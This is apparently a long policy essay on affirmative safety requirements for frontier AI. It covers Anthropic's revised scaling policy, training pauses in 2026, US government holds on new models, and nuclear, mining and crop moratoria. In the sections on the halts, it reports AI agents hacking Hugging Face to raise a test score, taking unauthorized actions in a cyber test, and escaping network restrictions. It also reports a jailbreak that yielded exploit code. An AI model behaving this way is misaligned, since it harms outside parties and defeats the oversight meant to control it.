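In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, a rule much like an affirmative safety requirement. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Later that year, both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their training anyway, for weeks at a time. These episodes are the closest thing so far to a test of what a developer does when it can't easily meet its own condition for continuing.

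### The commitment of 2023

The RSP consisted mostly of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. The company called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because those levels were for models several generations away.

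Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could scale up its models faster than it could comply with the matching safety procedures. The pause would end once the safeguards were in place.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended policies of this kind in 2023 as "pauses done right". Critics thought them too weak. One complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause, for how long, or what would allow it to resume. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the security requirements alone could trigger a pause. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

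Hubinger was right that the policy contained an explicit promise to pause, but the critic's objection about resuming had some merit. Hubinger said Anthropic had also committed to work out the conditions for the next level by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and nine months later it still described the higher levels as "largely undefined".

The promise also had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the governance institute GovAI, points out that the policy's first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much broader. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its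 own safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

The October 2024 revision also changed the burden of proof. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance and required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This brought the policy closer to an affirmative safety requirement. But the revision also removed one trigger for stricter safeguards. A model that could copy itself and survive without human help would now prompt further evaluation instead, because Anthropic had decided that this ability, at the level it first considered, did not require ASL-3 safeguards.

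### Why Anthropic withdrew it

The policy worked reasonably well as long as Anthropic could meet it. When it revised the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the ASL-3 requirements had led it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons misuse at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version.

Anthropic gave three reasons for expecting trouble at higher levels. The first was that it was unclear what its models could do. The models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

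The second reason was what Anthropic called an "anti-regulatory political climate". It had hoped that as models improved, governments would see the danger and help coordinate the more demanding safeguards. The third was that some of these safeguards might be "outright impossible to implement without collective action". Its example was a security standard designed to stop the most capable state hackers. The research organization RAND called this standard "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies.

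Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but wrote that this would "undermine the intended spirit of the RSP". It instead changed the structure of the policy before its models reached those levels. In the new text, Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges in the same passage that this situation "has not yet arisen".

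Williams and Freund report a further justification, which is relevant to any rule that lets a company judge itself. Under the old policy, announcing that a model had crossed a high threshold could commit Anthropic to very expensive safeguards or a pause. The company therefore had a reason not to announce it, which might mislead the public about the risk.

### What replaced the promise to pause

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. One of its recommendations for the industry is that when models have the opportunity to commit serious sabotage, their developer should make a "strong argument" that the models will not do so in ways that substantially raise the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should ideally decide which developers have to make such arguments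 and whether the arguments are good enough.

That is close to an affirmative safety requirement, so Anthropic still supports the idea as a rule for everyone. But it said about these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The company unilaterally promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments", and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. An outside reviewer must examine a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that matters for judging the risk. For now, a model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

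Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving highly capable models. First, if it has such a model or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such an argument, Anthropic will wait until its own safety measures are at least as good.

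Neither promise applies when a company is in a close race with a careless competitor. Supporters of the original policy probably cared most about that case, since that is when a company is most tempted to continue without adequate safeguards.

### How outsiders judged the change

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively, mainly because they thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible signal of danger, whereas a report that admits high risk and justifies continuing would get much less attention. They worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

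Their view became more favorable after a closer reading. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they preferred honesty about its constraints to a promise it would not keep. They also valued the new risk reports, though these still relied mostly on what the company chose to disclose. But they argued that if Anthropic thought the problem was collective action, by its own logic it should push harder for regulation.

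Mowshowitz agreed that an open withdrawal was better than a quiet breach, but he still considered it a broken promise. People had relied on the earlier policy when deciding whether to trust Anthropic or work there, and he thought the reversal would make agreements among companies and governments harder. He concluded that Anthropic now had "no commitments, only statements of intent". He quoted Anthropic employee Drake Thomas, who still thought the new policy was better but conceded that it was "pretty poor judgement" for the company and its staff to have made the early commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be.

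Mowshowitz also quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who said "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models." Within six months, Anthropic had paused some of its training.

### The halts of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI then announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra, and would slow its development (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, August 7, 2026). The company cited both events on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

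In August, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks while other work continued. It added monitoring tools designed to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying behavior, and to stop the model automatically if nobody could resolve the alert in that time. The largest planned run remained on hold.

Anthropic disclosed a similar pause two weeks later. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

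On September 20, an OpenAI agent working on an information-retrieval task got around the network restrictions in its training environment and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its newest models and stopped running them with access to tools. ChatGPT and the company's service for software developers continued as normal, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, noted that the security upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

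That pause ended on October 1. OpenAI had blocked the escape route at two layers, and it decided to abandon the affected training run and start a new one with more measures to keep the model aligned. By November, it was running frontier training without live internet access.

Anthropic announced its next halt on November 30. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. He said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay.

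*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Anthropic kept its current models available and moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety projects. Other research continued. The delay will last at least six weeks, and *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic therefore sets the condition for ending the delay and decides whether it has met it.

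### How much time the delay buys

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may be a substantial commercial sacrifice for Anthropic, but the AI Futures Project's model suggests that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, according to *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland thought that this estimate was slightly too low.

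The effect is small largely because the delay does not stop Anthropic's research. Amodei announced another experiment that would affect research more directly. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it to improve later models. Lifland estimated that if this practice continued throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Like Lifland's estimate, this result comes from the AI Futures Project's model, so it is not independent confirmation.

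A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had paused at all, or had just finished pretraining one set of models and needed the time and computing power for their later training anyway. Another commenter replied that if such a public announcement were false, someone inside the company would probably expose it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, criticized the summer's pauses more broadly, telling Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions.

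### Does a company give up any condition it cannot meet?

A cynical reading of this record is that a developer will rewrite any safety condition that might stop it. Anthropic rewrote its condition before it had ever been forced to stop. It could do this because it wrote the rule, judged its own compliance and approved the changes. Mowshowitz saw a pattern, since many people had also understood from Anthropic that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, which it later did.

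Anthropic says the condition was unworkable only because it applied to one company. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies likewise wrote that every company is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown. If Anthropic had simply wanted to get rid of safety conditions, it would also have had little reason to keep the two promises to delay, although both depend on circumstances that may never occur.

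The halts of 2026 count against the most cynical reading. Anthropic raised its own standard in the autumn, fell short of it and postponed a major training run, although no law or agreement required its competitors to do the same. The halts also count against a strong version of Anthropic's explanation, because companies evidently can slow down alone when the delay is only a few weeks. This delay may have put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than usual, since OpenAI's own safety problems had slowed it by about the same amount that autumn, as one commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out.

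A long halt would be a much harder test of these promises. After the incidents, the companies could work on particular weaknesses, such as network filters and monitoring, and resume within weeks. They did not have to show that the next model would be safe, which could take years. Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Amodei has given him little reason to expect such a pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

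On balance, competition explains why Anthropic would not promise a long halt alone. It does not explain everything, because only two of the company's three reasons depend on what others do. Governments could change the political climate and help with security, but the biology trial would have been just as slow and its results just as ambiguous if every developer had been under the same rule. Those developers might still have been unable to meet the condition, and would then have shared an interest in getting it changed.

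### What a law would change

The chief executive and another senior officer propose changes to the RSP, and the board approves them. A legislature would have to amend a statute in public, where opponents could object. A regulator could also decide when a model had crossed a threshold. A company could then no longer avoid the consequences by declining to announce it, although it would still have a reason to present its evidence favorably. Most importantly, a law would also bind the company's domestic competitors.

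A national requirement would not bind foreign companies. Amodei estimated that American models were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a government that made its companies wait for years would face the argument that Anthropic made about itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) therefore proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate and that global coordination be attempted, and said that some of the measures would need government support. It also said that pacing did not mean halting training. Anthropic has also suggested a global mechanism that could slow or pause development if the leading laboratories took part and could prove that they had slowed. A mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down.

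A law would also have to settle what happens when the evidence is ambiguous. In his November essay, Amodei proposed letting the government block the training or release of a model that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public". Read literally, this puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas the recommendations in Anthropic's RSP put it on the developer. Only a law that followed the RSP's recommendations could become a de facto moratorium.

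Lifland supported giving the government the power to block training, but expected disputes over its decisions because the science of risk assessment is so weak. That weakness was Anthropic's first reason for giving up its own thresholds. A company that lacked the required evidence of safety could rewrite its own policy and continue training, but a strict statute would make it stop until it found the evidence or persuaded the legislature to change the law.

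## Models held back by the US government in 2026

In June 2026, the US government held back two companies' frontier models, although no statute required developers to prove that their models were safe. It ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models, and it asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Both restrictions ended within three weeks.

### A voluntary framework for the most capable models

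The first step was Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models", for which the order set no compute threshold.

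Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for these models. Under it, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order did not set an acceptable level of risk or let officials refuse a release. It states that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing AI models.

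That clause may have been a legal necessity as much as a policy choice. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argued that the administration could lawfully have created such a regime only under existing statutory authority, which the order did not invoke, or a new act of Congress. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that disagreement within the administration over how restrictive and mandatory the testing should be had delayed the order for weeks.

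### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar every foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from accessing either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for all customers.

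The letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested less capable models and reported that they could do the same.

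Anthropic had presented a good deal of evidence of Fable 5's safety before releasing it. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organizations had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. The model was still recalled three days after launch. Under a well-designed approval system, a developer whose model passed the required tests could be more confident that it would stay on the market, although the regulator would still need some way to act on new findings.

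Anthropic objected much as critics of affirmative safety requirements do. It wrote that no developer could probably achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks currently, and that a rule of recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company had an interest in arguing this, but its technical claim is plausible, since it had said at Fable 5's launch that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

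### Export controls on access to a model

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license for certain exports. According to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

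Neither fits the order well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals everywhere. The letter also treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not one. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked it.

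Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible defense of the order. Foreign laboratories can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers, so giving them access might amount to handing over the technology. But existing rules don't restrict the release of ordinary compiled software to foreigners inside the United States, even though engineers can sometimes recover the original code from it. The essay calls the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain". The government's position was stronger for employees who worked directly with the model's weights.

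A customer with staff in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls a week later. An agency can stop the use of a model for weeks on a disputed reading of the law, because a lawsuit usually takes longer to decide.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He said officials had acted on their own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026), and that CAISI had done the assessment work. The hearing did not establish what level of risk had triggered the letter.

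### How Anthropic got its models back

US officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it addressed the government's security concerns, according to people cited by Fortune (2026). On June 26, Commerce let selected US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for that model. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first because officials trusted its users. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence.

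According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier in between. This smaller AI system detects and blocks dangerous requests, and it stopped the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless programming requests. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

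Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had made a broader commitment to "proactively detect and address security risks" in the models, according to a letter quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*.

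Officials accepted a fix for one known weakness, further testing and promises about future conduct, none of which proved that Fable 5 was safe from jailbreaks. Anthropic repeated in the same announcement that this was probably impossible for any model. If officials had ever meant to apply the standard that Anthropic feared, they had dropped it by the end of the month.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

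Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to give it only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. A source told Axios that they asked because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that the administration wanted to be sure of the safeguards on models this powerful.

OpenAI complied on June 26. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the first group at around 20 organizations. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that this sort of government process should not become the long-term default, and that it was complying because doing so looked like the best route to a wider release. OpenAI had judged that Sol, the most powerful version, did not reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. The government was therefore asking for more caution than OpenAI had planned, although the company also cited the limits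 of its tests as a reason for a phased release.

After further testing by CAISI and meetings with officials, OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, 13 days after the limited launch. Sam Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). He said government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

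### Whether this was licensing

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official denied it, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when to release their models.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, rejects that description. He wrote in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. In his view, the order to Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, so OpenAI's compliance was voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post published by the think tank FAI on the day GPT-5.6 appeared, similarly described the June 2 order as creating an involuntary system of preapproval.

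The best evidence for this view comes from the administration. When a member of Congress asked whether the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. But OpenAI began discussing GPT-5.6 with officials before Anthropic withdrew its models, so the threat may not fully explain its cooperation.

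Calling this "licensing" also makes it sound more orderly than it was. A licensing agency normally publishes its requirements and then decides on applications. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent framework for when to use it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the result as the worst version of licensing, arbitrary and imposed after the fact. The critic quoted there suspected that officials were less worried about the model than eager to punish Anthropic, which had tried to limit military uses of Claude. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that revenge wasn't the only motive, but without a published standard, outsiders can't rule out that it played a part.

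### Compared with an affirmative safety requirement

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Affirmative safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer had to show | After the order, that it had addressed officials' security concerns | That its safeguards satisfied officials | Before acting, that the risk is below a set level |
| Was the standard public? | No | No | Yes, if the law specifies the level |
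| What stopped | Foreign access by order, and all customer access in practice | General release | Training, release or both |
| How long it lasted | 19 days for Fable 5 | 13 days | Until the developer has the evidence |
| What ended it | A new safeguard, testing and promises | Testing, talks and undisclosed changes | Sufficient evidence |

The government did not order a company to stop training in either case. The directive could still have interfered with research at Anthropic, because it barred foreign employees from using Mythos 5 for two weeks. A government that wanted to slow development without saying so might find this more effective than a ban on sales, but there is no sign that officials had that aim.

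The burden of proof also shifted to Anthropic during its case. At first, the company could release its models without permission, and the government had to decide to intervene. After the government intervened, the models stayed offline until Anthropic satisfied officials, so any remaining doubt counted against the company. Doubt also counts against the developer under an affirmative safety requirement, but Anthropic learned of its burden only after the launch.

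The episode met only some of the conditions for a de facto moratorium. The government enforced its order immediately, and no developer could have passed if the test was perfect resistance to jailbreaks. But the order applied to one company, and officials accepted less than proof. They could do so easily because they had never committed to a standard. A regulator bound by a published limit on catastrophic risk would have had less freedom to do this.

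The type of risk also helped keep both halts short, because engineers can fix and retest a safeguard against misuse within days. If Commerce had demanded strong evidence against hidden misalignment, a new classifier would not have provided it, and the models might have stayed offline for much longer. The two cybersecurity halts are therefore a poor guide to how long a halt would last if the government required broader proof of safety.

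### The framework remains secret

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed the document to write its own rules.

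The government released 132 pages of records in September, but they revealed its AI evaluation framework only "very partly" (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). It then refused to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government's letter of October 30 withheld 60 pages in full, including a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

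Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it. There seems to be less reason to keep the basic rules of a voluntary program secret. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

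Neither the June order nor September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence specifies what evidence a developer would need to satisfy the officials who held back Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, though the accord's safety audits may give officials better evidence about how companies manage risk.

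## Other industries where a safety demand could not be met

The halts of June 2026 ended quickly, partly because officials had never committed to a standard. In other fields, governments have set a standard and then found that nobody could meet it. California still bars new nuclear plants because no method for disposing of their waste exists. Wisconsin granted no permits for sulfide mines for almost 20 years, and the European Communities stopped approving genetically modified crops for nearly five years. Aviation regulators set a limit on catastrophic failures, but they certified aircraft even though no software test could confirm that the aircraft met it.

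### California's nuclear moratorium

The main provision of California's 1976 law, quoted in LegalFix's *Section 25524.2*, bars the state's Energy Commission from certifying a new fission plant until it finds that a "demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste" exists and that the federal government has approved it. The commission must report its finding to the legislature, which can reject it. The law exempted four reactors at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre.

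A utility could not meet this demand on its own, because permanent disposal is a federal responsibility. The federal government was supposed to start accepting spent fuel by 1998, and Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site. According to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026), technical and legal challenges, poor management and licensing delays have hindered the program. The Energy Commission has never made the required finding.

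Most utilities had supported the law. They hoped it would ward off Proposition 15, a ballot measure on nuclear power, according to the Online Archive of California. Voters rejected the measure, but one of the utilities soon lost a project because of the law. San Diego Gas & Electric had been planning a plant called Sundesert since 1972. In December 1977, the Energy Commission gave it preliminary approval at half the proposed size, and a month later advised the legislature not to exempt it from the law. San Diego State University's *San Diego Gas and Electric, Sundesert Nuclear Power Plant Collection* explains that the commission had found no flaw specific to Sundesert and was objecting to the waste problem shared by all nuclear plants. A legislative committee then rejected an exemption by nine votes to four, Hutchison reported in *California may drop nuclear-power plans*.

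The commission continued to accept applications. In a March 1978 order, it called its negative finding advisory and promised to keep reviewing new evidence (*California Energy Commission Order Denying Petition*, forwarded to the federal regulator by Ryan, 1978). But it could not grant a certificate, and a new plant took 12 to 14 years to plan. Pacific Gas & Electric had spent at least $10 million on one project before filing a notice of intention. Few companies would spend that much while hoping for a federal breakthrough, so the condition discouraged new projects long before any plant was ready for a final decision.

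Two utilities challenged the law, and in 1983 the Supreme Court upheld it in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*. The majority held that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, so a state could not block construction because its safety concerns had not been met. But states could decide whether a power plant made economic sense, and California argued that a backlog of waste could lead to unpredictable costs and shutdowns. The Court accepted this economic concern as the law's purpose and declined to look for the state's "true motive". It concluded that Congress had left the states enough authority for nuclear development to be "slowed or even stopped for economic reasons".

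California's condition survived because the Court did not treat it as a safety rule. If Congress reserved AI safety to the federal government in the same way, a state's affirmative safety requirement would probably be void.

The opinion also describes how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handled the same uncertainty. In 1977, an environmental group asked the NRC to stop licensing reactors until it had determined that a method of permanent disposal existed. The NRC refused, citing progress toward disposal facilities and the availability of temporary storage. California and the NRC both knew that nobody had a working disposal site, but only California required a demonstrated solution.

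### Fifty years later

California's moratorium is still in force. A 2026 bill would have ended it, but legislators reduced the bill to a study that spring (ExchangeMonitor, *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban*, 2026). Governor Newsom signed the weaker version on September 30. It gives the Energy Commission until January 1, 2028 to assess new nuclear plants and recommend changes to the moratorium (GovBuddy, *AB 2647*, 2026). On the same day, he signed a law to plan for fusion power (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry*, 2026), which the 1976 restriction doesn't cover.

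The number of reactors the law prevented is hard to estimate. A federal trial court found that the utilities would revive their plans if the restrictions were removed, but the utilities later said they would not build unless courts also struck down much of the state's certification system. Repeal has not guaranteed construction elsewhere. Kentucky ended its moratorium in 2017 and still had no nuclear generation in 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear*. California also continued to use nuclear power from outside the state. Its utilities own part of a plant near Phoenix, Arizona, and receive some of the plant's electricity, according to Penn (2026), *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*.

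New Jersey had a similar condition and dropped it in April 2026. Its coastal permitting law had required an NRC-approved method for disposing of radioactive waste, a requirement the state called "an outdated standard that cannot be met". The state can now approve a plant if it stores its waste in line with NRC rules. Nobody had solved permanent disposal, but legislators had decided that safe storage was good enough, as the NRC had in 1977.

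According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), 14 states adopted some restriction on new nuclear plants, and almost half of them have removed it over the past decade. The Alliance attributes the recent repeals to rising demand for electricity, climate goals and the need for reliable clean power. These factors changed what states would gain from new reactors and had little to do with new evidence about waste.

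### Wisconsin's "Prove It First" law

Mining sulfide ores for metals such as copper and zinc exposes the rock to air and water, which can produce acid that carries metals into rivers and groundwater. In 1998, Wisconsin decided to issue no more permits for mining these ores until someone had shown that it could be done cleanly.

The Wisconsin Legislature's *1997 Wisconsin Act 171* (1998) required the state's Department of Natural Resources to make two findings, based on information from a permit applicant. The first was that a mine in acid-generating sulfide rock in the United States or Canada had operated for at least ten years without polluting surface water or groundwater through acid drainage or heavy metals. The second was that such a mine had been closed for at least ten years without causing this pollution. Campaigners such as Norton (2017), in *Wisconsin and the Dangers of Sulfide-ore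 Copper Mining*, described the law as requiring a single mine that met both tests, but its wording allowed an applicant to use a different mine for each.

The act defined pollution as damage that led to a violation of any environmental law, as determined in a legal proceeding, so one small violation could disqualify a mine. A settlement counted even if the company admitted nothing. Pollution that no authority had acted on did not meet this definition, but the legislature partly closed that gap by also requiring monitoring data that showed no significant environmental pollution. It also excluded badly contaminated sites on a national cleanup list and mines with no surviving owner to hold liable.

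The first serious attempt to satisfy the law was for the Crandon project, a deposit of 55 million tons of zinc, copper and lead ore. The company proposed three example mines, in Arizona, California and northern Canada. By April 1999, the Wisconsin DNR was starting to verify the examples, according to its *Status Report on the Review of the Crandon Mine* (1999). The mining company BHP Billiton sold the project four years later. ZNetwork's *Crandon Mine Update, Wisconsin*, an account sympathetic to the mine's opponents, reports that the examples had not withstood scrutiny. Local people had been fighting the mine since 1976, so the law was probably not the only reason for the sale.

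Supporters of repeal later pointed to Flambeau, a copper and gold mine in Wisconsin itself. It operated from about 1993 to 1997, which was too short for the first test, but it had been closed long enough for the second. Whether it had stayed clean was disputed, and LexBlog notes that monitoring after the closure found elevated copper.

The Sierra Club saw the shortage of examples as a reason to keep the law. It quoted a geochemist who knew of no sulfide mine anywhere that had met the criteria without degrading the original water quality over the long term. Tom Tiffany, a state senator who led the campaign for repeal, argued that every deposit is unique, so another mine's success or failure is irrelevant (Tiffany, in *How Wisconsin can help America make things again*). He wanted the DNR to judge each application using current science and technology.

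Tiffany had identified a real weakness in the law. The two tests did not depend on the applicant's own plans, so a company with an excellent design could not get a permit until it found a suitable example elsewhere. But he went too far in calling other mines irrelevant. If nobody can find a clean mine in two large countries with a long history of mining, that is fairly strong evidence that the next one will pollute too.

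Legislators voted for repeal on November 7, 2017, and the change became Act 134, as Axley's *Recent Updates to Wisconsin’s Mining Law Have Taken Effect* explains. Nobody had met the demand, and the state did not replace it with an easier version, so applicants now face only the ordinary permit process. Mining has been slow to return. The state has since let a company drill for metals at the Bend deposit in a national forest, according to Clean Wisconsin's *State approves mining companies’ request for more drilling in northern Wisconsin*. But WPR, the state's public radio network, reported after the repeal that regulators had approved only one nonferrous mine in more than four decades. They approved that mine, Flambeau, before the 1998 law, so permits had been rare even without a moratorium.

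### Europe's halt on modified crops

In the European Communities, which had no statute like Wisconsin's, companies applied to sell genetically modified crops under a 1990 directive that required a separate safety assessment of each product. If member states disagreed about an application, the European Commission proposed a decision and national representatives voted on it.

In June 1999, environment ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would act to suspend new approvals of genetically modified products until the European Communities adopted rules on labeling and tracing them. Seven other governments took a softer position, closer to an affirmative safety requirement. They said they would not authorize a product until someone had demonstrated that it had no adverse effect on health or the environment, which, taken literally, requires proving a negative.

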